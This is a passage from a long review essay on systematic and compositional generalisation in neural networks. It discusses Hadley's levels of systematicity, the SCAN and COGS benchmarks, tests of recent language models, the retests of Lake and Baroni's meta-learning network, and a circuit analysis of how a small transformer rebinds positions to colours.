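| Quasi | "Jane saw Tom", "Bob knows that Mary saw Jim" | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" |
| Strong | "Look at the otter", "This is an otter" | "This otter is chasing the other one" |

A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences in which every word is in a grammatical position it already occupied in training. For example, training might include "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object, but never both in the same sentence. A quasi-systematic network can also handle clauses inside other sentences, but it can handle "Tom" as the object of such a clause only if "Tom" was the object of a simple sentence in training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle a word in a position that it never occupied in training. Hadley imagined a child at a zoo who learns "otter" when her mother points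 at one and soon makes it the subject of a sentence. Experiments had shown that young children understand newly learned nouns in sentences within minutes, and Hadley concluded that people are strongly systematic.

Nobody had shown that the networks were more than weakly systematic. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained one on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences in a small language, and it interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly. But each of the ten nouns filled a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For a noun to be missing from that position in training, all 200 would have had to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the choice was random. The experiment therefore tested only weak systematicity. So did Chalmers's experiment with active and passive sentences, for the same reason.

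### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) returned to the question using an artificial language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each of which translates into one sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right.

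Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. The first split was random, with 80 per cent for training. The second used all commands that need up to 22 actions for training and those that need 24 to 48 for testing. In the third, the training set included one command, such as "jump", only on its own, along with full sets of combinations for the others, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The test set contained "jump twice" and every other combination with "jump". They ran this version twice, once with "jump" and once with "turn left".

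The networks did very well on the random split and badly on the length split. On the third split they mostly succeeded with "turn left" and failed almost completely with "jump". This is because the action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many training sequences, whereas JUMP appeared only alone. The network's internal states fit this explanation. Its states for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the closest state to that of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

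One network that mostly succeeded with "turn left" still made 45 errors, all in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds don't have this kind of gap.

A year later, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that some of the tests were easier than they looked. They removed the connections that tell a network what it has just produced. Without them, a network can still translate a SCAN command by moving a pointer along it and converting one piece at a time. The table gives the percentage of test commands each kind of network got right.

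| Test | Best networks of Lake and Baroni | Two cut-down networks of Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8 | 100 and 100 |
| Length | 20.8 | 11.7 and 17.8 |
| "Turn left" | 90.3 | 92.0 and 90.8 |
| "Jump" | 1.2 | 2.7 and 0.7 |

When Bastings and colleagues reversed the task, making the networks turn actions into commands, the cut-down networks fell from 100 per cent to 61 and 51 per cent on the random split. A high SCAN score therefore doesn't require much ability to combine things. Cutting down the networks did not help on the length split, and it helped with "jump" only when the training set included some commands combining that word with others. With eight such commands, the cut-down networks reached about 99 per cent.

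Many methods now score close to 100 per cent on SCAN, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), they either need extra training data or change the architecture drastically, in ways that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. One system, in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), reaches 99.6 per cent without training on SCAN, but it has to be given the grammar, so the result leaves open whether a network can find the rules for itself.

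### COGS and ReCOGS

SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a harder test in which a network translates English sentences into logical forms. The logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" specifies that there is a hedgehog, a cake and an event of eating, and that the hedgehog is the agent of that event. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but the test includes it as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog" and "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". Translating such sentences correctly would show strong systematicity in Hadley's sense.

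COGS tests 21 cases in which the test sentences differ systematically from the training sentences, with a thousand test sentences for each. Networks trained only on COGS scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary held-out sentences but 16 to 35 per cent on these cases, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Other researchers later raised the transformer's score from 35 to 81 per cent by changing how it encodes word positions and training it for longer, but scores on three of the 21 cases remained close to zero. Two of these involved deeper nesting than in training, and the third required the network to interpret "The cake on the table burned" after seeing phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects.

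Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced much of this failure to the format of the answers in COGS. Each variable has a number that depends on the position of its word, so the cat is x_1 in "A cat rolled Lina" and x_3 in "Lina rolled a cat". The choice of variable names doesn't change what a logical form means, but an answer counts as wrong in COGS unless every number matches.

Deleting the "x" and the underscore, which carry no information, raised a transformer's accuracy from 62 to 81 per cent on names that it had seen only in isolation and had to interpret as objects. Deeper nesting was difficult largely because of length, since longer sentences need variable numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues supplied the higher numbers by joining existing training examples end to end, which added no deeper nesting. The networks then beat all published results on the deeper-nesting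 cases.

The evidence from the sentences about cakes on tables is less clear. Moving some objects to the front of their training sentences raised the transformer's accuracy from 0 to 19 per cent. Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it to as much as 83 per cent, but the subjects of these sentences have descriptive phrases attached, which is close to what the test was withholding. Wu and colleagues also doubt that this case is fair, because a learner who meets such phrases only in objects could reasonably infer that the language allows them only there. Johnson made the same point about a network that rejects "Sue loves John".

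ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, keeps the meanings but replaces the position numbers with random ones. Networks now get some answers right in every case, but ReCOGS is harder than COGS overall. When Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering, scores rose, so the networks had been relying on the match between variable numbers and word order. The format of COGS had made the networks look worse in some cases and better in others.

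### Current language models

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) contains the recent test closest to the original example about John and Mary. Each prompt states two relationships among three people or things, and the model must infer another that follows from them. The test covers 14 settings, including family trees and comparisons of age. Among 11 open-weight models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones answered reliably in most settings when given names that were new to them.

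Models also do well with invented words. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash made only one mistake between them in 160 answers when identifying the grammatical class of invented adjectives and verbs. But recognising a word's class is easier than using the word correctly in a new sentence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested whether models could follow rules from invented languages, and every model showed some sign of following all but the hardest rule.

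People still seem to generalise better than models when they can't rely on meaning. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended the grammatical pattern of a new verb even when they attached no meaning to the verb. The models did so only when they could draw an analogy with words of similar meaning. This matters for the 1988 argument because a classical process is supposed to apply to the form of an expression whatever its content. However, people rarely have to learn meaningless words outside a laboratory.

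Other results are weaker. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models can identify negation and the part of a sentence it applies to only "to some extent" when the examples in the prompt don't include that sentence. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could infer a hidden arrangement from the prompt and use it in a new task. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better than open-weight models, especially when the arrangement was a line. They still did not fully solve the task.

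Some pretrained models still do poorly on SCAN. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the benchmark's own training sets. With ordinary training they scored 12 and 18 per cent on SCAN's length split, both below the 20.8 per cent of the best recurrent network of 2017. Rewarding correct final answers raised the scores to at most 23 per cent. On COGS the same models scored 81 to 84 per cent. Both models are far weaker than today's best, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of language models, but they do show that pretraining on a lot of text doesn't by itself remove the failure on SCAN's length split.

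Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge that a gap between neural networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before". They point out that people aren't perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models are less accurate at assessing whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge.

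### When nobody knows the training data

Hadley's levels of systematicity depend on how the test sentences differ from the training data. To show that a model is strongly systematic, a researcher must know that the tested word never appeared in the tested position during training. Kim and Linzen could guarantee this for "hedgehog" because they generated every training sentence. When a company trains a model on trillions of words, outside researchers cannot guarantee this, and the training data certainly includes sentences about people liking hedgehogs. An impressive answer from such a model might therefore require only weak systematicity, or none.

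*COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles for testing how models recombine transformations, faced this problem. It controls the training data for its own models, but it could only test leading commercial models by putting five examples in the prompt, and it treats their scores as a rough baseline.

Ivan Vegner and colleagues, in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves. This may be slightly too strict, because a researcher can invent a word, use it in one position in the prompt and test it in another, which comes close to Hadley's definition. But the model's training data may include many similar exercises, possibly including SCAN and its answers, and the researcher can't tell how much they contributed to the result.

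### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Even if we know all the training data, a model's behaviour may not show how it represents what it has learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, but Vegner and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers have often answered it with evidence about behaviour. Psychologists know this problem well. In one test of whether animals understand "same" and "different", the animal sees two red shapes and has to choose two blue shapes over a red one and a blue one. Some animals passed by responding to how much variety each set contained, without comparing any relations.

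Vegner and colleagues separate three situations. In the first, a model behaves systematically on a test that doesn't really require it, such as SCAN's random split, so the result isn't evidence either way about the model's representations.

If a model passes a valid test, meaning one that requires systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it must have systematic representations. Only an examination of its internal states can confirm this. If "valid" instead meant that only systematic representations could produce a pass, the inference would be true by definition. Vegner and colleagues add that a model that passed without such representations would overcome the 1988 challenge. It would refute the claim that systematic behaviour needs them, but a single example wouldn't pass the necessity test.

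Finally, a model that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them, much as a distracted child can fail a test of something the child understands. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer of the second kind. Researchers could read the hidden variables of a task from its activations, but the model didn't use them on new combinations and got those wrong. In a large model, one part could likewise build a structured representation that a later part doesn't use.

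Behavioural tests can show how far a network's abilities extend, and they can rule out some explanations. For instance, a lookup table of training sentences can't explain a correct answer for "The baby liked the hedgehog", because that sentence isn't in the training data. But correct answers don't show whether the network has a single state for "hedgehog" that it uses for both subjects and objects, whether it records the role separately, or whether either state causes the answer. Circuit research can investigate these questions most easily in networks whose training data researchers control completely, such as those Lake and Baroni later trained by meta-learning.

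## Meta-learning experiments and their retest

In 2017, Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks failed almost completely when SCAN required them to combine "jump" with other words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard transformer could match people on a test of this kind if it was first trained on many similar tests. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Meta-learning means training a system on many different tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. They presented the result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Other researchers have since retested the published networks and found many errors, some on problems very close to those in the original test.

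### The task

Each problem is a tiny invented language. Four of its words name colours, and three are functions that rearrange or repeat the colours of the words around them. In the main test, the functions were:

- "after", which reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, so "x after y" gives y and then x;
- "thrice", which repeats the colour of the word before it three times;
- "surround", which places the colour of the word on its left on both sides of the colour of the word on its right.

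People taking the test saw nonsense words instead of these English names, and had to work out what the words meant from 14 examples. The words and colours varied from person to person, but the examples always had the same structure. Here is one version from the paper's supplement.

| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| blicket wif | pink, pink, pink |
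| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| blicket zup fep | pink, red, pink |
| fep zup dax | red, yellow, red |
| blicket kiki fep | red, pink |
| dax kiki blicket | pink, yellow |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red, pink, pink, pink |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red, red, red, pink |
| fep kiki dax zup blicket | yellow, pink, yellow, red |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink, red, yellow, red |

In this version, "wif" means thrice, "zup" means surround and "kiki" means after. "Gazzer" appears only on its own, as "jump" did in SCAN, and all ten test queries combine it with at least one function.

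One of the two longest queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The examples with "wif" show that "dax wif" is yellow, yellow, yellow. Those with "zup" show that the outer colour comes from the word on the left, so "gazzer zup fep" is green, red, green. "Kiki" reverses the order of the parts on either side of it. In the last example in the table, pink comes first and the whole output of "fep zup dax" follows unbroken, so "kiki" applies after "zup". Likewise, "blicket kiki fep wif" shows that "wif" triples its own word before "kiki" reverses the order. The answer is therefore yellow, yellow, yellow, green, red, green, which is two circles longer than any of the example answers.

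### Practice on 100,000 problems

Lake and Baroni's network is a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. One half reads the input and the other half writes the circles. For each query, the input is a single string containing the query and all 14 examples, with special symbols marking where each example ends and where its answer begins.

The network trained on 100,000 problems, which Lake and Baroni call episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. "Dax" might mean red in one episode and be a function in the next, so memorising its meaning would not help. The functions also varied, each taking one or two arguments and arranging them in a pattern of up to eight places. For example, one function turned "x lug y" into y, x, y, x, x. The training procedure adjusted the network's weights to make the correct answers to the queries more likely. Every example in an episode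 also served as a query, so training included copying answers from the examples.

Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights for the test, so it could learn the new language only from the examples in its input. They had excluded the combination of "after", "thrice" and "surround" from training, regardless of the words and colours used to express it, but training did include individual functions of the same kind.

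The model's success depended on this practice. Lake and Baroni trained the same type of transformer in the ordinary way on only the 14 examples, and in ten attempts it never answered a query correctly, even though they stopped training at the most favourable point. Training it beforehand on all the material from the 100,000 episodes, but without the examples that accompanied each query, didn't raise its accuracy either.

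### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people recruited online. The participants learned each function separately before seeing the combinations, and the examples stayed on the screen so that memory would not limit them.

The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, so there are two ways to score it. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer each time, the best of ten training runs got every query right. The average across the ten runs was 92.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, according to their supplement. To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni instead drew answers at random according to the best network's probabilities.

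| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All queries correct | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle per word, as if every word were a colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "after" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in overall accuracy is less impressive because Lake and Baroni chose the mix of training answers to approximate the human score. They trained this version of the network on the correct answer for 80 per cent of queries and on a typical human error for the other 20 per cent. The network's errors therefore show that it can learn to reproduce human mistakes, but not that practice in combining words is enough to cause them. The best run's perfect score is better evidence of systematic behaviour, since the network had to ignore the errors in its training to achieve it.

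The main test did not favour the network over a symbolic explanation either. Lake and Baroni scored several models by how probable each made people's actual answers, with higher scores being better. A symbolic program that had the correct rules and sometimes made the same two kinds of error scored −357.2, and the network scored −358.1, a difference too small to matter. The network did better on a second task, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. It scored −693.1 against the symbolic program's −1,008.5, but it had been trained on other participants' guesses, and the program could not adapt to them.

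### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni also tried MLC on the two older benchmarks, creating new episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the existing training data. In one SCAN episode, for example, "jump" might mean WALK and "run" might mean JUMP, while words such as "twice" kept their usual meanings. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
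|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, 18 cases with words in new uses | 6.08 | 0.87 |

These are large improvements, but the shuffling also makes the test easier by Hadley's standard. In some training episodes "jump" takes the place of "walk", so the network processes "jump twice" many times, although with another meaning. At test it still has to infer from an example that "jump" now means JUMP and use that meaning throughout a new command, but it no longer has to handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in training.

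MLC had a 100 per cent error rate on SCAN's length split and on the three COGS cases that involve new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to productivity, which they regard as largely distinct from systematicity. That explanation is reasonable for longer commands and deeper nesting, but less convincing for "The cake on the table burned", which only puts a familiar kind of phrase in a new position.

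### New queries in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas circulated a first version of their reply in 2023 and published the full study in June 2026. They examined how far the network's success extended beyond the ten published queries. They tested the best network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes could not have come from training on human errors.

The retest kept the 14 examples and used 100 randomly generated queries in the same language. It tested the network on each query with every assignment of words and colours. The network solved 51 of the queries under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

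The 25 complete failures are hard to interpret. Lake and Baroni made sure that the examples determined the order of the functions in their own queries, but the examples may not determine it in every random query. A network that consistently chose a different order would get such queries wrong every time and still be systematic. That explanation doesn't fit the 24 queries that the network solved only under some assignments. Changing which nonsense word means which colour doesn't change the problem, so a system that applied a rule to the form of the query would get all the versions right or all of them wrong.

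Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one failure in detail. Lake and Baroni's test included "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which means "green surround green after green thrice", and the network answered it correctly. The answer is six green circles however one orders the functions, so this query cannot reveal a mistake in the arrangement. Its near-copy makes such mistakes visible by replacing the first word with a colour from the other examples, as in "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", for which the correct answer is green, green, green, red, green, red.

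Some of the network's wrong answers fit a second reading, in which "surround" applies to everything that follows it and red appears at both ends. The table separates these from answers that fit no reading. It covers 4,320 assignments of words and colours, first with the examples in a fixed order and then with the order shuffled, as Brenden Lake had suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas.

| Answer to the near-copy | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
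|---|---|---|
| Strictly correct | 46% | 64% |
| Fits the second reading | 24% | 22% |
| Fits neither | 30% | 14% |

Even with credit for the second reading, the network scores only 70 per cent in the fixed order and 86 per cent in the shuffled one. That credit is generous, because someone who used all the examples would reject the second reading. The example "fep zup dax kiki blicket" has the same arrangement of "surround" and "after", and its answer begins with pink, whereas under the second reading it would begin with red.

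Lake and Baroni's best network solved the query worked through above, which was also in their test and follows the same pattern with three different colours. So the difficulty comes from a particular choice of words within a familiar structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare it to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

Accuracy on the near-copy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. With the examples in fixed order, the network was strictly correct 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green but only 16 per cent when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised the figure for yellow to 41 per cent, far below the 76 per cent for red. Each percentage has a standard error of less than two points, so chance can't explain the differences. Training had assigned colours to words at random, and nothing in the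 task makes yellow special. Training may have left this network with a less useful internal vector for yellow. If so, another run might do worse on a different colour.

### New rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the language by replacing "thrice" with rules that repeat a colour some other number of times, and they adjusted the examples to match. In the original training, every function had produced patterns two to eight places long. The network could learn rules that repeated a colour two to eight times, but it did so less reliably as the number rose, and shorter patterns had been more common in training. It could not learn rules for one or nine repetitions.

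The failure at nine resembles the failure on SCAN's length split, since the network was never trained to write more than eight circles. The failure at one is more surprising. The network often wrote single circles in training, because the examples for the colour words have one-circle answers, but none of its training functions left their argument unchanged. People might also hesitate over a word that seems to do nothing, given how often Lake and Baroni's participants produced one circle for each word.

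The network failed even at copying whenever the rule lay outside the range from two to eight. Copying should have been easier still, because the query was identical to one of the examples and the network only had to find that example and reproduce its answer. It had been trained to do exactly this.

Lake and Baroni had reported much better results with new rules. They found 26 that had never occurred in training, and their three best networks applied these with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But all 26 were eight places long. There are only 256 ways to fill eight places with two arguments, so if these 26 were the only ones missing from training, the networks had already been trained on about nine in ten.

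In the most informative experiment, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of pattern lengths. When they left out length four but kept the lengths on either side, the network could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. A learner with a general idea of repetition would do this easily. When they made all lengths from two to eight equally common, the network had difficulty generalising at all. The network's success with MLC thus depended on details of the training mixture that have no obvious connection with combining words.

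### A second retest

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* describes an independent retest of the published network that was trained partly on human errors. Tim Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers to every query in Lake and Baroni's set of test episodes. The network was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time in the three worst episodes. These are extreme cases, since a typical run of this version scores about 95 per cent across the set when it gives its most probable answers.

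The episode with the lowest score had one word for "twice" and another for "thrice", and the network often treated the first as the second. The word for "twice" appeared only once in the examples, in a combination with the word for "thrice", but the examples were enough to show that the two words differed. Neither kind of human error in the training data would turn "twice" into "thrice", so the network had not learned this mistake by imitation.

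*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* also questions how new the test episodes were. If one ignores the names of words and colours, 179 of the 200 had a combination of three functions that was already in the training set. High scores on those episodes could therefore come from recognising a familiar combination and filling in the new labels. This criticism doesn't apply to the test that people took, because Lake and Baroni excluded its combination of functions from training.

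### Learning or pretraining?

Goodale and Mascarenhas also dispute the method's name. They compare MLC with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a standard technique in which a network trains briefly on each practice task and the procedure then adjusts its starting weights to make this brief training work better. The network also trains on each new task. In MLC, by contrast, each language is a single long input, and the weights never change after the practice phase. They conclude that MLC has only one level of learning and is closer to pretraining, the general training a language model receives before anyone uses it for a particular task.

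They conclude that a network trained with MLC cannot learn a word or colour missing from its original vocabulary, whereas MAML lets researchers add new symbols and train the network further to learn them. One group used MAML to train a network on small formal languages and then trained it on English, whose vocabulary was entirely new to it.

Irie and Lake (2024) define meta-learning more broadly in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They say that a network that reads examples in sequence and uses them to answer a query is learning from those examples, and that researchers had built meta-learning systems of this type by 2001. They argue that MAML is more limited in one respect, because it learns only a good starting point for a fixed learning procedure, whereas a network such as Lake and Baroni's also has to discover the procedure.

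Russin and colleagues describe the same idea as two loops. The outer loop changes the weights during training. The inner loop takes place in the network's activations as it processes the examples, and it can have properties that the outer loop lacks. Each new language is therefore another problem of a type already covered in the outer loop, but the query is new relative to the examples that the inner loop learns from.

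Both sides agree about what happens inside the procedure, so much of this dispute is over a word. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question doesn't depend on that word. If pretraining reliably produced minds that could think all the structural relatives of any thought, that would matter as much as if meta-learning did. The point about vocabulary is more substantial. Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2023 that their network could not produce new symbols, and they suggested adding a mechanism that copies them from the examples.

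### How much the failures count against MLC

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply to either retest. In their original paper, they warned that meta-learning alone would not help a standard network with episodes unlike those in its training, and Irie and Lake repeat the warning. Repeating a colour nine times is clearly unlike the training episodes, so the failures with new rules confirm this limit. The difficulty with length four shows that the limit is tighter than a reader might have guessed.

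The failures within the original language are more damaging. Lake and Baroni's warning doesn't cover the near-copy, which uses the same words, functions and examples as the published test and contains only familiar parts.

A defender can reply that people make mistakes too. Lake and Baroni's participants got about a fifth of the queries wrong. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a person can have a systematic ability and still slip for incidental reasons. Someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill after an unpleasant experience with a man of that name. They tested the network trained only on correct answers because it was the most likely to be free of such slips, but it still had gaps.

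No participant in the original experiment saw the near-copy, the 100 random queries or the new repetition rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this but strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and they leave it to MLC's defenders to test this. Without those results, it would be unfair to assume that people would do better in every case.

 

People are often sensitive to the order of examples, and they may find some of the random queries ambiguous, but they seem much less likely to succeed when the isolated colour is green and fail when it is yellow. Adults also have long practice in counting to four, so the network, which had not been trained on four repetitions, was at a disadvantage compared with any human participant.

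The other main defence is that the network needed wider practice. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, suggest that people acquire their ability to combine ideas through such practice, though innate features of the brain may also be necessary. Children get better at learning words and composing rules with age. Russin and colleagues concede that existing training sets for meta-learning are narrow and unlike a child's experience. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text offers some of the right practice, because writers often introduce a new concept and then use it in new combinations. They propose training larger models on more varied problems.

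Lake and Baroni tested this idea themselves on GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. It answered 58 per cent of the queries correctly when the examples ran from shortest to longest, and 14 per cent when their order was random. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the higher figure as evidence against the value of wider training, but a result from 2023 is weak evidence about current models. The experiment that left out length four is a better reason for doubt, because training on the neighbouring lengths did not produce a general rule for repetition. But it used a very small network and a narrow set of tasks, so it does not show what broader training would do.

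Such a network might have a general procedure that sometimes fails, or many narrower procedures that cover most cases. Researchers have since traced the circuit in a related network, which allows a more direct answer.

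## The circuit inside a network trained by meta-learning

Both retests judged Lake and Baroni's networks by their answers, as the original experiment had. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* observes that Lake and Baroni did not use ablations to study what the network had learned to represent. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) later trained a smaller transformer on a simpler version of the task and traced how its attention heads produce an answer. They found that the network applies a function by tracking positions. It matches each colour in an example's answer to the position it came from, then takes the colours from the same positions in the new question.

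### A simpler task

The task has the same form as Lake and Baroni's, with letters in place of the nonsense words. Tang and colleagues explain the circuit with this episode:

| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A S B |
| Meanings of the colour letters | A = red, B = blue, D = pink |
| Example of the function S | B S D = pink blue pink |

In the example, B comes before S and D comes after it. The answer gives the colours of D, B and D, in that order, so S means "right, left, right", and the answer to the question is blue, red, blue. B is on the left of S in the example but on the right in the question, much as John changes places between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A network that had only associated blue with the middle of the answer would get the question wrong.

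A full episode has three or four colour letters and two to four functions. There are nine letters and six colours, and each letter's meaning again varies between episodes. Functions take one or two arguments, and the function's letter is always the second symbol. Answers are two to five colours long.

Tang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 episodes, and it was 94 per cent accurate when tested on 2,000 others. An earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), reported 98 per cent accuracy for a network of the same design.

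No test episode repeated a whole set of colours and functions from training, but individual parts could recur, and the functions almost certainly did. There are only 60 ways to fill two to five places with two arguments, and only four ways to repeat a single argument two to five times. The training episodes together contained at least 20,000 function definitions, so they must have included nearly all of these patterns. The network could in principle have memorised them and learned to recognise which one an example illustrates. A score of 94 per cent doesn't rule this out, so the evidence against it has to come from inside the network.

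### Unbind, rebind, produce

The network has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the answer one colour at a time. Each has two layers, with eight attention heads per layer. Cross-attention heads in the decoder bring information from the input to the answer. Tang and colleagues divide the algorithm into three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce. They identified six main heads and named each after its function.

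| Step | Head | Location | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Primitive-retrieval head | Encoder, layer 2 | Brings each colour in "pink blue pink" the position of its letter, D or B |
| Unbind | Function-retrieval head | Encoder, layer 2 | Brings the same colours the position of S |
| Rebind | Question-broadcast head | Encoder, layer 1 | Brings the A in "A = red" and the B in "B = blue" their positions in the question, 1 and 3 |
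| Rebind | Primitive-pairing head | Encoder, layer 2 | Passes position 1 from A to red and position 3 from B to blue |
| Produce | RHS-scanner head | Decoder, layer 1 | Goes through "pink blue pink" in order and collects the positions 3, 1, 3 |
| Produce | Output head | Decoder, layer 2 | Finds the colour with each position in the question and copies it, giving blue, red, blue |

Unbinding turns the example's answer into a list of positions. D is the third symbol in "B S D" and B is the first, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3. This takes two heads because an example can appear almost anywhere in the input. If the input contained only the parts shown earlier, with a separator between them, B, S and D would be tokens 17, 18 and 19. The number 19 alone isn't enough to determine D's role. But if S is token 18, D comes right after the function and must be its right-hand argument. Tang and colleagues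 infer that the network compares the two positions this way.

Rebinding labels each colour with the position of its symbol in the new question. In "A S B", A is first and B is third. The question-broadcast head sends these positions to the places in the input that define A and B, and the primitive-pairing head passes them on to the colours, so that red is now labelled 1 and blue is labelled 3.

The decoder then begins with a start marker. The RHS-scanner head, named for the right-hand side of the example, attends from this marker to the first colour in the example's answer and retrieves the 3. The output head matches it with the 3 on blue and copies blue into the answer. From that first blue, the scanner head attends to the second colour in the example's answer and retrieves the 1, so the output head copies red. At the next step, the scanner head retrieves another 3 from the third colour,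 and the output head copies blue again.

The output head selects by role and copies whatever fills that role, as an attention head could in principle do for John and Mary. Its queries come from the example and its keys from the question, and the two match on position alone. If A meant yellow instead of red, the positions would stay the same and the head would copy yellow.

This is also a simpler form of binding than Smolensky's tensor products, which need multiplication because they combine all the pairs in one pattern. In this network, each colour token has its own residual stream. "Red" and "first" share one vector, and "blue" and "third" share another, so the network can add a position to a colour without confusing the two pairs.

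In the 2025 version, Tang and colleagues also wrote the solution as a short program. For each position in the list, the program looks up the letter at that position in the question and then the colour that the letter stands for. The network gives the same answers, but it attaches the positions to the colours before it produces any output, so the output head can go straight from a position to a colour. Anyone who says that the network implements a symbolic algorithm therefore has to specify which one, because two programs can give identical answers through different intermediate steps.

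### Finding the heads

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Before choosing a colour, the network gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each decoder head adds to the correct colour's logit. They used this method, called logit attribution, to identify the output head. For the first three colours of an answer, this head attended most strongly to the correct next colour more than 90 per cent of the time. For later colours, two other heads in the same layer partly made up for its errors. The output head's output also closely matched the vectors that the network uses to choose the corresponding colours, as one would expect from a head that copies.

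Tang and colleagues next used path patching to find out how the output head locates the right colour. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other effects alone. They froze the output head's queries and replaced the encoder heads' direct contributions to its keys with averages, except for the contribution of one head. If the output head still attended to the right colour, that one encoder head was enough. The primitive-pairing head did best on this test. Repeating the procedure one step further back identified the question-broadcast head.

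On the query side, the method led to the scanner head but no further, because no single encoder head was enough. The scanner head needs both the position of the letter and the position of the function. Tang and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure, removing one encoder head at a time while keeping the rest. They looked for the largest drop in the output head's accuracy, which identified the two retrieval heads. This reversed procedure would have worked poorly for the keys, where more than one head supplies the same information.

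These experiments show which heads matter but not what information they carry. To find out, Tang and colleagues compressed the heads' outputs to two dimensions and labelled each point with a position. On the question side, the points formed clear clusters for first and third place. Removing both the question-broadcast head and another head that does a similar job destroyed the clusters at the primitive-pairing head. On the example side, the position information survived when the two retrieval heads were the only working heads in the encoder, and removing either one disrupted it.

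The evidence is weakest for the step that compares the position of a letter with the position of its function. The ablations show that both positions are necessary, but not how the network combines them. Tang and colleagues left the multilayer perceptrons out of their analysis because an earlier study of a different transformer had found them less important for related tasks. That is a reasonable way to begin, but the perceptrons could be doing part of the comparison in this network.

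### Swapping two positions

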